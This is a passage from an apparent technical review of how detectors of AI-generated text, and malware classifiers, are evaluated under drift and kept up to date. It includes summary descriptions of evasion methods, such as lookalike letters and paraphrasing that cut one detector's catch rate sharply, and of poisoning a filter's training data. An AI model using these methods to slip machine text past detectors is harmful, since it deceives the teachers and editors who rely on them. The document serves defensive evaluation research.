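A detector needs one test for drift and another for evasion. Malware researchers have the most developed method of testing for drift. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) asked why published malware classifiers had F1 scores of up to 0.99 when malware was still a problem. They found that much of the discrepancy came from how researchers had chosen their test data.

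### What mixed dates do to a score

The team collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and re-ran two well-known classifiers. Drebin checks each app for a long list of features, such as permissions. MaMaDroid looks at which functions call which. The table gives their F1 scores when the team varied only which dates the training and test apps came from.

| Dates of the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
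|---|---|---|
| Training and test apps mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps later than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless apps and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training apps from 2014, test apps from 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use. Random mixing puts at least one member of nearly every malware family into the training set, and a classifier that has seen one member can often recognize the rest. When harmless apps and malware come from different periods, a classifier can do well by detecting an app's age. For example, if all the malware predates a certain system function, any app in the dataset that calls the function must be harmless.

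The share of malware in the test set matters as much as the dates. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a collection that was 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues trained it on 90% malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the first test set and 0.18 on the second, so a high F1 on a test set that is mostly malware is little evidence that a detector works.

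Pendlebury and colleagues turned these findings into three rules:

1. Past only: every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Same period: the harmless and malicious items in each test period must both come from that period.
3. Real ratio: the share of malware in the test set must match the share in real use. The training set can have a different share if that helps the classifier.

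The rules changed which classifier looked best. MaMaDroid had the best published scores but came last under all three rules. A neural network that used Drebin's features came first over the two years, although Drebin did better for the first few months.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and added Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced. The gap between mixed and time-ordered tests therefore depends on the field, and measuring it for machine text requires tests on text.

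### One number for several periods

A test in time order gives one score per period. To compare classifiers by a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed Area Under Time (AUT). Let f₁, f₂, …, f_N be the values of any performance measure in N successive periods. Then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] / (N − 1)

Each term averages the scores from two neighbouring periods, so AUT is the area under the line joining them, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

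Suppose a frozen text detector catches 99%, 95%, 27% and 90% of the texts from four successive model releases. The averages for each pair of neighbouring releases are 0.97, 0.61 and 0.585, and the mean of those three averages is the AUT, 0.72.

A detector that caught 72% of the texts from every release would also have an AUT of 0.72, but its users would know that it misses about a quarter of machine texts and could allow for that. Users of the first detector would see two excellent results and then, without warning, miss nearly three-quarters of the third model's texts. Reports of an AUT should therefore include the detector's lowest result on any release, which is 0.27 for the first detector and 0.72 for the second.

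The lowest value is also needed because AUT counts the first and last periods half as much as the others. If the drop to 27% came at the fourth release instead of the third, AUT would rise to 0.83, even though the detector would end the test at its worst.

Other summary measures can also make a collapse look mild. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) measures decay with the Theil–Sen slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of periods. One extreme value barely affects a median, so the slope suits gradual change, such as a slow rise in false positives. For the four releases above, the slope is a loss of about 3.5 percentage points per release, which looks like gradual decay.

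Yu and colleagues score a detector by its average change in AUROC since a base version, divided by one plus the standard deviation of the changes, times 100. Dividing by the spread makes an erratic loss look smaller. The detection rates above fell by an average of 28 points from the first release, and the formula gives them a score of −22. A detector that was 28 points below the first release at every later version would score −28, so the detector that collapsed would look better. *WaveDetect* (2026), which tests a new detector on the same model versions, has a more useful format that gives the mean AUROC, its standard deviation and the largest change between versions for each model family.

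### Feeding a filter its mail in order

Spam researchers had tested filters in time order years earlier. Cormack and Lynam, in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, took all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, of which 82% were spam. They gave the messages to each of 11 filter set-ups one at a time, in order of arrival. After each verdict they told the filter the correct label, so it could learn only from mail that had already arrived.

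To get correct labels, Cormack and Lynam had the recipient recheck a message whenever a filter's classification differed from its label. They repeated this until the labels stopped changing.

Cormack and Lynam ran SpamAssassin with only its fixed rules alongside filters that kept learning. Over eight months, the fixed filter's miss rate rose from about 7.7% to 11.4%, which shows that the spam had become harder to catch. The learning filters showed no apparent decline. Running both kinds let them separate how much the mail had changed from how well the learning filters kept up.

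The feedback in this test was immediate and always correct, which is better than even email filters usually get. With its learning component on, SpamAssassin missed 1.5% of the spam when the user corrected its mistakes and 7.5% when the user didn't. Text detectors get much less feedback, because a teacher usually can't tell who wrote an essay.

Detector makers have correct labels for the texts they generate with each new model, so a chronological test for machine text should go release by release. The tester runs the detector on the new model's texts, then lets the maker train on them before moving to the next release. A frozen copy of the detector serves the same purpose as SpamAssassin's fixed rules. Nakajima and Mizuno compared maintenance scenarios that work in much the same way.

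### The clock is the release date

For machine text, the relevant date is when the generator was released. A detector trained on GPT-4 output has training examples similar to an essay generated with GPT-4 last week, but it may have none similar to an essay from a model released last week.

A random split takes no account of time. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for evaluating detectors, compares 26 of them on 2,000 texts split 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. All the machine texts came from one small Qwen3 model, so the comparison shows which detectors can learn to recognize that model but gives no evidence about how they would do on the next one.

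Pendlebury and colleagues recommend making test periods as short as possible, as long as each contains a statistically meaningful number of items, with at least 1,000 as a rule of thumb. For Android apps, that meant periods of a month. Text researchers can generate as many texts as they like, so each model release can have its own test period. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) instead groups 15 models into three generations (2023 to early 2024, 2024 to 2025, and 2026). Broad groups like these can hide a collapse in detection of a single model's texts. If a detector catches 95% of the texts from four models in a group and 4% from the fifth, the group average is 77%, which looks like a moderate decline.

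The tester also has to know which version wrote each text, and to save the texts while that version is available. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) generated the machine texts for *RAID* in November 2023. By January 2024 OpenAI had withdrawn one of the models, and Cohere did not give version numbers for its models, so the team could not add matching texts later. Nakajima and Mizuno specified each model by a fixed version name or, for downloadable models, by an identifier for the exact copy of the weights.

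Prompts can also leak from training into testing. If the same prompt produced both the training and test texts, a detector may learn how models respond to that prompt. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of Kazakh text, uses separate prompt templates for training and testing.

### Human text from the same period

Detector tests usually pair old human text with new machine text, which breaks the rule that both should come from the same period. If every human text in the collection is ten years old, a text that mentions a recent election must be machine-written.

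Mirror text removes some of the differences between the human and machine halves of a test set, because a rewrite of a 2012 abstract is still about 2012 research. But typography can still reveal which half is machine-written. Converting the text to plain characters changed 46% of Nakajima and Mizuno's machine rewrites but only 17% of their human abstracts.

Adding mirrors doesn't make the human half of the collection newer. A false positive rate measured on 2012 abstracts doesn't show how many of a journal's human authors the detector will wrongly flag this year. The machine half is also dated, since none of the rewrites cover this year's subjects.

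According to Pendlebury and colleagues, breaking the same-period rule biases the result if it happens in the test data but not if it happens only in the training data, although it may then make the classifier sensitive to irrelevant clues. Verified current human text is scarce and expensive, so testers should get it first. A maker who has to train on old text can still find out how much harm that did, but only by testing on new text.

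The dates of human-written samples also need checking. The Kazakh benchmark uses encyclopedia passages last revised by April 2022 and news pages that a web crawler had saved by November 29, 2022, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An early date doesn't rule out machine translation, as the benchmark's paper notes. Dugan and colleagues took scientific abstracts only from papers published in 2023 or later so that the generators could not have memorized them, but a chatbot may have helped to write some.

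Dates in the text could also influence the verdicts of language models used as detectors. To check for this, Desai and colleagues changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 and ran each detector on both versions. They also ran each detector twice on the unchanged documents to see how many verdicts would differ by chance.

Human text can be tested separately, by the year it was written. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trains a detector on reviews from 2021 and applies it to about 2,000 reviews per year from 2022 to 2025. Testing by year is the right way to track changes in human writing, but nobody knows which of the later reviews people wrote without help.

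Both classes should come from the same kind of source as well as the same period. Herzog and colleagues mainly used a malware collection called Hypercube, in which the harmless and malicious apps come from a single app market and carry their publication dates. Even with monthly updates, the classifiers' F1 fell severely on Hypercube, fell mildly on another collection, and did not fall on two others. A tester who used only one of those last two could have concluded that monthly updates solved the problem.

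### Class ratio and threshold

The real-ratio rule is easier to follow with text than the same-period rule, because a tester can work out the effect of any class ratio from the two error rates. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the real share of machine text, then the share of flags that are correct is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The table applies this to a detector with a 1% false positive rate, before and after a new model cuts its detection rate from 95% to 27%. For simplicity, it assumes that all machine text after the release comes from the new model.

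| Share of machine text | Correct flags before | Correct flags after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 96% |
| 10% | 91% | 75% |
| 2% | 66% | 36% |

In a test set that is half machine text, a detector's flags look almost as reliable after its performance collapses as before, but where machine text is rare, most of the texts it now flags were written by people.

Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps so that classifiers would learn from a wide range of malware. That is sensible for training, but an F1 score measured on such a set doesn't apply to real use, where estimates of malware's share of Android apps range from 6% to about 19%. Kan and colleagues advise researchers to reassess this figure regularly. The share of machine text is even less certain and differs between a school and a content farm, so testers should report results for several shares.

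Current human text matters most for setting thresholds, because a few unusual human texts determine where a strict threshold falls. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of RAID's human texts. This made the comparison between detectors fairer and showed that no threshold brought ZeroGPT's false positive rate below 16.9%. But RAID's news articles come from a collection published in 2006 and its film reviews from one published in 2011, so the same threshold could flag a very different share of today's articles and reviews.

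The number of human texts limits how strict a threshold can be. If a tester sets a threshold that flags 1% of 1,000 human texts, the actual false positive rate can, by chance, be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 texts, the range narrows to roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

The tester should set the threshold on one batch of human text, measure the false positive rate on another, and then keep the threshold fixed in later periods. Resetting it each time would hide any rise in false positives.

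### Evaders need their own test

Pendlebury and colleagues describe deliberate evasion as the worst case of drift and leave it out of their time-ordered tests. Evaders respond to the finished detector, so no existing collection can contain their texts.

RAID includes 11 ways of disguising machine text, such as adding spaces, swapping letters for lookalikes from other alphabets, and paraphrasing. Dugan and colleagues assumed an evader who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector. The results depended heavily on both the disguise and the detector. At a 5% false positive rate, lookalike letters cut Originality.ai's detection rate from 85.0% to 9.3% but barely affected GPTZero's (66.5% to 66.2%). Paraphrasing raised Originality.ai's rate to 96.7%. An average over a fixed list of disguises therefore depends on which ones the testers included.

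### Three designs checked against the rules

| | RAID, by Dugan and colleagues | EvoBench, by Yu and colleagues | Nakajima and Mizuno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past only, by release date | No. Eleven generators from 2019 to 2023, not tested in release order | Partly. Successive releases in most families, but also modified versions of one model | Yes. 23 versions in release order, with retraining at each step |
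| Both classes from the same period | No. Human collections published from 2006 to 2023, machine text from November 2023 | No. Four of the five human collections date from 2018 or 2019 | Partly. Human abstracts from 2009–18, with mirrors and plain typography |
| Real class ratio | Can be calculated, because the false positive rate is fixed | Cannot be calculated, because the main results are AUROC | Can be calculated from the two error rates |
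| Threshold on current human text | No. Set at 5% on the benchmark's own human text | No threshold. Only 150 human texts of each kind | No. Set at 1% on separate abstracts from the same journal and years |
| Evaders who adapt | No. Eleven fixed disguises | No. Left out on purpose | No |

The three designs had different aims, so a "no" isn't always a fault. RAID compares detectors well across many kinds of text and generator settings. Nakajima and Mizuno's design comes closest to the malware rules and gives the best evidence about what happens when a new generator is released. All three lack human text from the same period as the newest generators, so none can show how often a detector would mistake human text for machine text today.

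### A protocol

A university, journal or detector maker could combine the best parts of these designs as follows.

1. Save a frozen copy of the detector, and record its version and the date of its newest training text. If it contains a language model, record that model's training cut-off too.

2. List the generators that companies released after that date, in order and by exact version name. Include successive models from at least two companies, of similar size and openness where possible, as Tolstykh and colleagues recommend. Add a few older models that people still use.

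3. Generate about 1,000 texts with each version as soon as it comes out, and save them. Use prompts that the detector's makers did not train on, from writing a whole text to lightly editing a human one. Vary the generator's settings as well. Dugan and colleagues found that a penalty on repeating words lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points.

4. Collect at least 2,000 current human texts of the kind the detector will judge, from people whose writing process someone can verify. If that is impossible, use text from before November 2022 and state that the false positive rate applies only to writing of that age.

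5. Set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on half of the human texts and keep it fixed. Measure the false positive rate on the other half, and again on a new batch of human text at least once a year.

6. Run the frozen detector on every version in release order. If the maker updates the detector, run the current version on each new generator before the maker trains on it, and afterwards check the updated detector on all the older generators.

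7. Publish the detection rate for each version, with the number of texts behind it. Give the lowest rate beside the AUT, and the share of flags that would be correct if 2%, 10% or 50% of texts were machine-written.

8. Test evasion separately. Give a person or an AI agent the same access to the detector that the public has, and a fixed number of attempts. Report the detection rate after one attempt, after 10 and after 35, and check that the rewritten texts keep their meaning. Repeat this for every new version of the detector.

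9. When a company releases a new model, first compare its vocabulary with that of the models in the training set. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest the distance between vocabularies as an early warning, because it takes only a sample of the new model's rewrites. If the distance is unusually large, stop acting on the detector's verdicts of "human" until the new model has been through steps 3 and 6.

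## How can a detector be kept up to date, and at what cost?

Malware researchers have measured the effort that most methods of keeping a classifier up to date require, and labeling takes the most. Before a classifier can learn from a new app, someone has to find out whether the app is harmful, which often takes an expert's time. The maker of a text detector, by contrast, already knows the label of any text it generates with a new model, but nobody may ever learn who wrote an essay that a student submits.

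### What labels buy

Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016 under several update regimes. They scored each regime by AUT, here an average of the monthly F1 scores.

| Monthly update | Labels over 24 months | AUT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 |
| Label about 1% of new apps | 709 | 0.708 |
| Label about 5% of new apps | 3,589 | 0.782 |
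| Label all new apps | 71,988 | 0.818 |

The first 709 labels produced more than half of the improvement from full labelling. The next 2,880 produced another 31%, and the last 68,399 only 15%.

Active learning improves a classifier with little labelling, because analysts label only the few new items that look most informative. Each month the classifier scores the new apps, analysts label the ones it is least sure about, and the classifier trains on these along with the old examples. Most new apps closely resemble apps already in the training data, so labelling them would improve the classifier little.

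Even full labelling left Drebin well below the F1 of 0.91 it reached on randomly mixed dates, because an updated classifier still has to classify each month's apps before training on any of them. More frequent updates help. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) used 3.7 million Windows files collected by the antivirus company Avast in the second half of 2019. Every week they trained a new classifier on the previous four weeks' files, with a threshold that gave about 0.1% false positives. In October, classifiers trained on September's files caught more than 95% of malware, while those trained on files from July and early August caught 60% to 75%.

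They also trained a reference classifier that had an unfair advantage, since its training data included files from the test period. It did only slightly better than the ordinary classifier with weekly updates on Avast's data, but 5 to 12 percentage points better with monthly updates on a public collection. The collections differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a cleverer method would add little when a classifier is updated weekly.

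Bošanský and colleagues then tried training on predictions of future malware. A generative network learned how malware families had changed in the past and applied the same changes to current samples. On the families that changed most, adding these predictions raised detection by up to 10% in some cases on Avast's data and slightly on the public collection. Adding samples altered to fool the current classifier, a more common technique, did not reliably help with later malware. This fits McFadden and colleagues' finding that hardening a detector and keeping it current bring largely separate gains. A text detector trained on many humanizers may be no better prepared for the next language model.

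### Choosing which cases to label

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) made each label more useful by changing how the classifier measures similarity. They trained it on apps from 2012, then gave it 200 labels a month until the end of 2018. A classifier that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average, the best earlier active learning method missed 14%, and theirs missed 9%. Its false positive rate was 0.48%, against 0.86% for the earlier method. In one setting, it matched the earlier method with an eighth as many labels.

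Their classifier places every app at a point in space. Training pulls apps from the same malware family very close together, keeps malware from different families fairly close, and pushes harmless apps at least twice as far away, so a new family tends to land near other malware. An ordinary version of this training treats two malware families as just as different from each other as malware is from harmless apps. With that version, about half of one new family landed in or near the harmless region.

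The same distances are used to choose which apps to label. The method treats the classifier's prediction for a new app as correct, pairs the app with similar training examples, and calculates how much the pairs violate the distance rules. Analysts label the 200 apps with the largest violations. In one case, this selected samples from the family causing the most misses, while the older method selected none, so the classifier recovered quickly from a sudden rise in errors. A text detector could use the same method by treating each generator as a family.

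In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) compared many update methods on Android apps and Windows programs. The table gives the average detection rate of one type of classifier, a random forest, at a 1% false positive rate. BADGE selects cases that are both uncertain and different from one another.

| Update method | Share of new items labelled by experts | Android | Windows |
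|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 71.9% | 56.6% |
| Self-labelling, 10% of new items | 0% | 71.8% | 52.1% |
| Self-labelling, 80% of new items | 0% | 67.9% | 48.1% |
| Random choice | 1% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| Least certain cases | 1% | 72.5% | 59.4% |
| BADGE | 1% | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| Random choice | 10% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| Least certain cases | 10% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| BADGE | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Full labelling | 100% | 83.1% | 86.7% |

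With 10% of the cases labelled, the better methods came within about three percentage points of full labelling. With 1%, the choice of cases mattered much more. On Windows programs, labelling the least certain 1% did worse than labelling a random 1%. Minnei and colleagues explain that a handful of uncertain cases can be outliers, or can come almost entirely from one class, which misleads the classifier about what has changed.

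### Do confidence scores find the errors?

Active learning assumes that a classifier is unsure about the items it gets wrong. Herzog and colleagues tested this on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024, using 16 combinations of a classifier and a confidence score. Each month they measured the share of a classifier's errors that were among its 400 least certain apps. Those 400 were on average 11.7% of the month's apps, so choosing apps at random would have caught about 11.7% of the errors. Choosing them by confidence score caught between 17.2% and 30.6%, so analysts who reviewed all 400 would still have missed more than two-thirds of the errors.

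Some classifiers made many errors in their most confident predictions. The typical error rate was 8.1%, but a score based on an app's distance from known examples had an error rate of 16.8% on the most confident 1% of its predictions.

Over the 30 months, 13 of the 16 confidence scores also became worse at ranking errors as less certain than correct verdicts, including the one Chen and colleagues designed. The probability that their score gave a wrong verdict lower confidence than a right one fell from 0.62 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance. This doesn't directly test their method, because Herzog and colleagues used a different score to choose the apps for labelling. On another collection, a classifier's F1 rose while its confidence ranking became much worse, so an operator who tracked only F1 would have missed the problem.

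### Refusing uncertain cases

An operator can also have the detector pass uncertain cases to a person instead of classifying them. This needs no retraining, but it takes reviewers' time and does not improve the detector.

Herzog and colleagues simulated sending uncertain apps to reviewers, with a threshold meant to select 400 apps a month. F1 on the remaining apps fell for 9 of the 16 combinations, in one case by 35.5 percentage points. The classifiers were often unsure about malware they had correctly caught, so refusing uncertain cases removed good detections faster than it removed errors. F1 rose by 6 to 7 points with four versions of a method called Transcendent, which compares each app with labelled examples of its assigned class and refuses apps that fit that class poorly. The workload was also hard to control. Although the team reset the threshold every month, the average share of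 apps sent to reviewers ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on the score used to select them.

Letting a detector decline to classify uncertain texts would do little against its worst failures. Suppose a journal uses a detector trained only on text from older models, and sends an editor every abstract that scores between the thresholds for 5% and 1% false positives. The editor would get 4% of the human abstracts and, by Nakajima and Mizuno's figures, about 31% of GPT-5's rewrites but only 10% of Muse-Glimmer's. Another 86% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites would still pass as human. The editor would have to decide who wrote each referred abstract, usually with no better evidence than the detector used.

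### Classifiers that label their own data

Self-labelling is meant to avoid the cost of experts. The classifier runs on new items, treats its most confident verdicts as true labels, and retrains on them. An Android system called DroidEvolver worked this way, using several classifiers together to label new apps. Chen and colleagues report that later research (Kan and colleagues, 2021) found that this quickly caused the system to poison itself.

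Self-poisoning can happen without an attacker. Suppose a new malware family appears, and the classifier confidently labels 90 of its first 100 samples harmless. Those 90 samples enter the training set with that label. The next version classifies the family as harmless with more confidence and may miss some of the ten samples the previous version caught. It labels those harmless too, and the error grows with every round.

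In Minnei and colleagues' experiments, self-labelling alone left both classifiers worse than no update at all, and on Windows programs the loss was larger when the classifier labelled more of its own data. Self-labelling helped only after experts had labelled a small share of the new items. When they labelled 1% or 2%, adding a modest number of self-labelled items improved the classifier further, but when they labelled 10%, the self-labelled items added almost nothing.

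Text detectors could easily have the same problem. A detector that misses most of a new model's texts would label them as human, and retraining on those labels would put machine text into the human half of its training set. Collecting recent web pages and keeping the ones that a detector classifies as human is a form of self-labelling, even if the aim is only to gather current human writing.

### Which labels are cheap for text

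Generating training text with a new model is cheap. Nakajima and Mizuno trained each of their detectors on 3,164 rewrites. If a rewrite uses 2,000 tokens and the model costs $10 per million tokens, the set costs about $63. At the $10 a text assumed earlier for paid writers, 3,164 new human texts would cost $31,640, about 500 times as much. Training is quick, at least for small detectors, which take Ren and colleagues about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

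A detector's maker can get correctly labelled examples of only some humanized text. It can subscribe to well-known humanizers and run texts of known origin through them, as Masrour and colleagues did with 19 tools. It can't do this for a prompt that someone has written privately. It also can't learn from its own traffic, as an antivirus company does, because it has no true labels for the texts people send it.

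Analysts can usually establish what an app does when a detector is unsure about it, but not who wrote an essay, so active learning is most useful for texts whose origin is already known. For example, the hard negative mining that Emi and Spero described searches old human documents for the ones that a detector gets wrong. A detector's maker could also generate more of its training text with the models and prompts that the current detector handles worst.

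Updating a detector on new generators can also make it worse at recognizing older ones. In *Multi-scale Feature Fusion-based Dynamic Framework using Continual Learning*, Sohail, Zan and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with elastic weight consolidation, which estimates which of the detector's internal weights mattered most for one group of generators and penalizes changes to them while the detector learns the next group. They divided generators into six or seven groups, roughly by date, and updated the detector on each group in turn without retraining it from scratch. Average accuracy was 95.8% on one benchmark and 92.4% on another, 5.9 and 8.0 points better than the standard model they compared it with. The test sets were half machine text and the newest generators dated from 2023, so these results don't show how well the method would work on a release like GPT-5 at a 1% false positive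 rate.

### One detector per generator, or one for all

A detector maker who has training text from every generator still has to decide how to combine it. Nakajima and Mizuno compared two designs that each covered all 23 of their model versions. The union screen uses 23 detectors, each trained on one version and given its own 1% threshold, and flags an abstract if any of them does. The pooled screen uses a single detector trained on a mixture of rewrites from all the versions.

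| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Rewrites missed, median version | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union, each detector at 1% | 11.9% | Below 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Union, recalibrated as one screen | About the same as pooled | 0.7% | About one in six |
| Pooled | 0.8% | 2.8% | 33.8% |

The union screen flags more human abstracts with every model it has to cover, from 1.4% with one detector to 11.9% with 23. The share grows because the detectors make partly different mistakes. If 23 detectors each flagged 1% of human abstracts, together they would flag about 21% if their mistakes were independent and 1% if their mistakes were identical.

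The pooled detector keeps false positives down but misses a third of the rewrites by the newest model, Muse-Glimmer, even though it trained on some of them. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone catches 97.4%. The pooled detector saw only about 140 rewrites from each version, because the total was fixed at 3,164, but more training data did not solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained it on all the available rewrites, it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's, and its results varied more from run to run. They kept the same small neural network and training settings, so a larger detector might do better.

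The recalibrated union looks like the best of the three. When its detectors' thresholds are raised until it flags about as many human abstracts as the pooled detector does, it misses only half as many of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. But every abstract has to go through 23 detectors, and the operator has to raise the thresholds again whenever a detector is added, which loses some detection each time. The union's accuracy also depends on already having the new model's rewrites.

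### Adapting to the texts under test

Ren and colleagues adapted a detector to evasive text at test time using positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. The labelled examples were human text, and the mixture was the batch of texts to be judged.

The idea depends on people using the same few models and tools. One text with an odd habit of phrasing proves little, but if 400 texts in a batch share a habit that is absent from known human writing, they probably have a common source. In Ren and colleagues' main method, the detector finds this group in five steps:

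1. Collect texts that people certainly wrote, and a batch of unlabelled texts.
2. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the batch. It can't fully succeed, because the human texts in the batch look like the known ones.
3. Estimate the share of the batch that is human. Suppose 10% of the known human texts get a very high human score, and 6% of the batch does. If no machine text scores that high, the batch is 60% human.
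4. In a batch of 1,000, set aside the 600 texts that look most human, and retrain the classifier with the other 400 as examples of machine text.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimate settles, then score the batch.

The same idea has a compact mathematical form. Let H be the known human text, U the unlabelled batch and f the classifier. The method looks for the f that minimizes

P_U(f(x) = human), subject to P_H(f(x) = human) = 1

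The condition requires the classifier to accept all known human text, so it also accepts the human text in the batch, which comes from the same source. It can then reduce the share of the batch it labels human only by rejecting machine text. Ren and colleagues prove that the best solution separates the two classes perfectly if some classifier can, and the method doesn't require knowing in advance how much of the batch is machine-written.

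To follow changes in human writing, they swap the roles of human and machine text. Machine text, which is easy to make, becomes the labelled class, and the classifier learns from the batch what current human writing looks like. The table compares adapted detectors with ordinary ones of the same size.

| Drift | Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, third round | Machine sentences caught | 49.2% | 99% |
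| New generator | Machine sentences caught | As low as 55% | Close to a detector trained on that generator, or better |
| Human writing, 2010 to 2020 | Human sentences wrongly flagged | 14.1% rising to 26.6% | 9.8% rising to 10.2% |

The results are impressive, but the adapted detector still wrongly flags about one human sentence in ten. The experiments used a threshold of 0.5 on single sentences, so they don't show how much of the lost detection adaptation would restore at a 1% false positive rate. The headline comparison is also affected by the difference in false positive rates. The adapted detector caught 93.3% of the evasive text, while Pangram caught 27.0% with almost no false positives.

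The method also needs a batch with enough similar machine text. Ren and colleagues found that fairly small amounts were sufficient, and that the method could handle several models at once. A company that receives thousands of texts a day could probably collect enough, but a teacher with 30 essays, three of them from three different chatbots, could not. The batch also has to resemble the known human text in everything except authorship. If the known essays are about history and the batch is about chemistry, the classifier can treat chemistry as a sign of machine writing.

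The method is less reliable when human and machine text change together. The version that uses labelled human text assumes that human writing has stayed the same, and the version that uses labelled machine text assumes that the detector's maker has examples of the models in use. Ren and colleagues tested the kinds of drift one at a time, but a working detector faces them all at once. If a batch contains both new human habits and text from an unknown model, the first version may mistake the new habits for machine writing, and the second may accept the unknown model's text as human. Even in their tests, the second version was worse at catching machine text. They suggest that detectors may need some labelled recent human writing to do well overall, which is the most expensive text to obtain.

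The proof also assumes that human and machine texts are separable. They were nearly separable in Ren and colleagues' experiments, even for single sentences. Where the two overlap, no amount of adaptation will let a detector tell which texts a person wrote.

Finally, whoever supplies the batch can manipulate the method. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that someone who controls 1% of a spam filter's training messages can make the retrained filter unusable. A public detector that adapted to its submissions would give every user a little of this control. A conference that adapts a detector only to its own submissions is less vulnerable, since submitting many fake papers is harder than pasting text into a website.

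An adapting detector is also harder to audit. The same essay could pass in one batch and fail in another because of what other people submitted, and testers can't measure the false positive rate in advance because the detector adapts to each batch as it arrives. An operator could reduce both problems by saving each adapted version and checking it on a fixed set of human texts before using its results.

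### When to update

The simplest approach is to retrain on a fixed schedule. This suits malware, where new samples arrive every day, but it fits language models badly. The 23 versions in Nakajima and Mizuno's study came out over about 38 months, roughly one every seven weeks, and only two of them, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, defeated a detector trained on the earlier versions. Monthly retraining would have been mostly unnecessary, and it could still have left a detector missing nearly all of the new model's text for weeks after either release.

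A drift alarm triggers retraining only when the incoming data change. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (August 2026), Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues tested three alarms that need no labels. One learns the region containing most of the apps in a batch, then measures the proportion of apps in the next batch that fall outside it. If that proportion changes by more than a set amount, the classifier is retrained. Another clusters the apps in neighbouring batches and checks for changes in how well the clusters separate.

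With the clustering alarm, a neural network averaged 94.8% accuracy, compared with 96.7% when retrained on every batch and 82.5% when never retrained. The alarm avoided more than 58% of the retraining. These figures overstate accuracy in real use because the team tuned the classifiers on the test data. The task was also easier than detection, since the classifiers only had to tell one malware family from another. Every app in the monitored stream came from a single family, so any change in that family affected the whole batch.

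In a stream of essays, a new model might write two out of 50, which would barely affect an alarm that works without labels. A new assignment would change nearly all 50 and could set off a false alarm. Without labels, the alarm also can't show whether the machine texts or the human ones have changed, and the two changes need different repairs.

Nakajima and Mizuno argue that new model releases, rather than elapsed time, should trigger the next check. They suggest vocabulary distance as an early warning, and with a suitable cut-off it would have caught both collapses without a false alarm. But they found this pattern after the fact, and nobody has yet set a cut-off in advance and tested it on later releases.

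Measuring the distance requires a sample of the new model's rewrites, and running the detector on that same sample gives the detection rate directly. The distance is therefore most useful when running the detector costs money for each text, or for deciding which models a training set must cover. A detector maker that already tests on every new model release could retrain only when the detection rate falls below a set level, such as 85%.

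Human writing changes more slowly and has no release dates, so updating the detector on a fixed schedule works better for it. Humanizers don't change at a steady pace, and many are never publicly launched, so the maker has to search for them by attacking its own detector after every update.

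## Could human and machine text become impossible to tell apart?

Updating a detector can work only while human and machine text still differ in some way. If models came to write exactly as people do, new training data would not help. Theorists have worked out how well the best possible detector could do for any degree of similarity between the two kinds of text. Their results help to show whether detectors have been failing because models now write more like people.

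### Total variation distance

The usual measure of similarity between human and machine text is the total variation distance (TV). Human writing and a generator can be thought of as two sources, each producing every possible text with some probability. For any set of texts, the share of human texts that fall in the set may differ from the share of machine texts that do, and TV is the largest such difference. It is 0 if the two sources are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if no text could come from both.

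Suppose essays come in only three styles. People write 50% of their essays in a plain style, 30% in a formal one and 20% in an ornate one, while a model writes 20%, 30% and 50% in those styles. The largest difference is 30 percentage points, as with the ornate essays (50% against 20%), so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3.

At a fixed threshold, the texts that a detector flags are also a set. The detection rate d is the share of machine texts in that set, and the false positive rate f is the share of human texts in it. Their difference cannot exceed TV, so

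d ≤ f + TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of machine texts that the detector flags and the share of human texts that it passes. It follows that

balanced accuracy = [d + (1 − f)] / 2 ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, no detector can catch more than 51% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate or exceed 75% balanced accuracy. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the overlap behind these limits is a property of the texts, not of the classifier. More training data can bring a detector closer to the limits but not past them.

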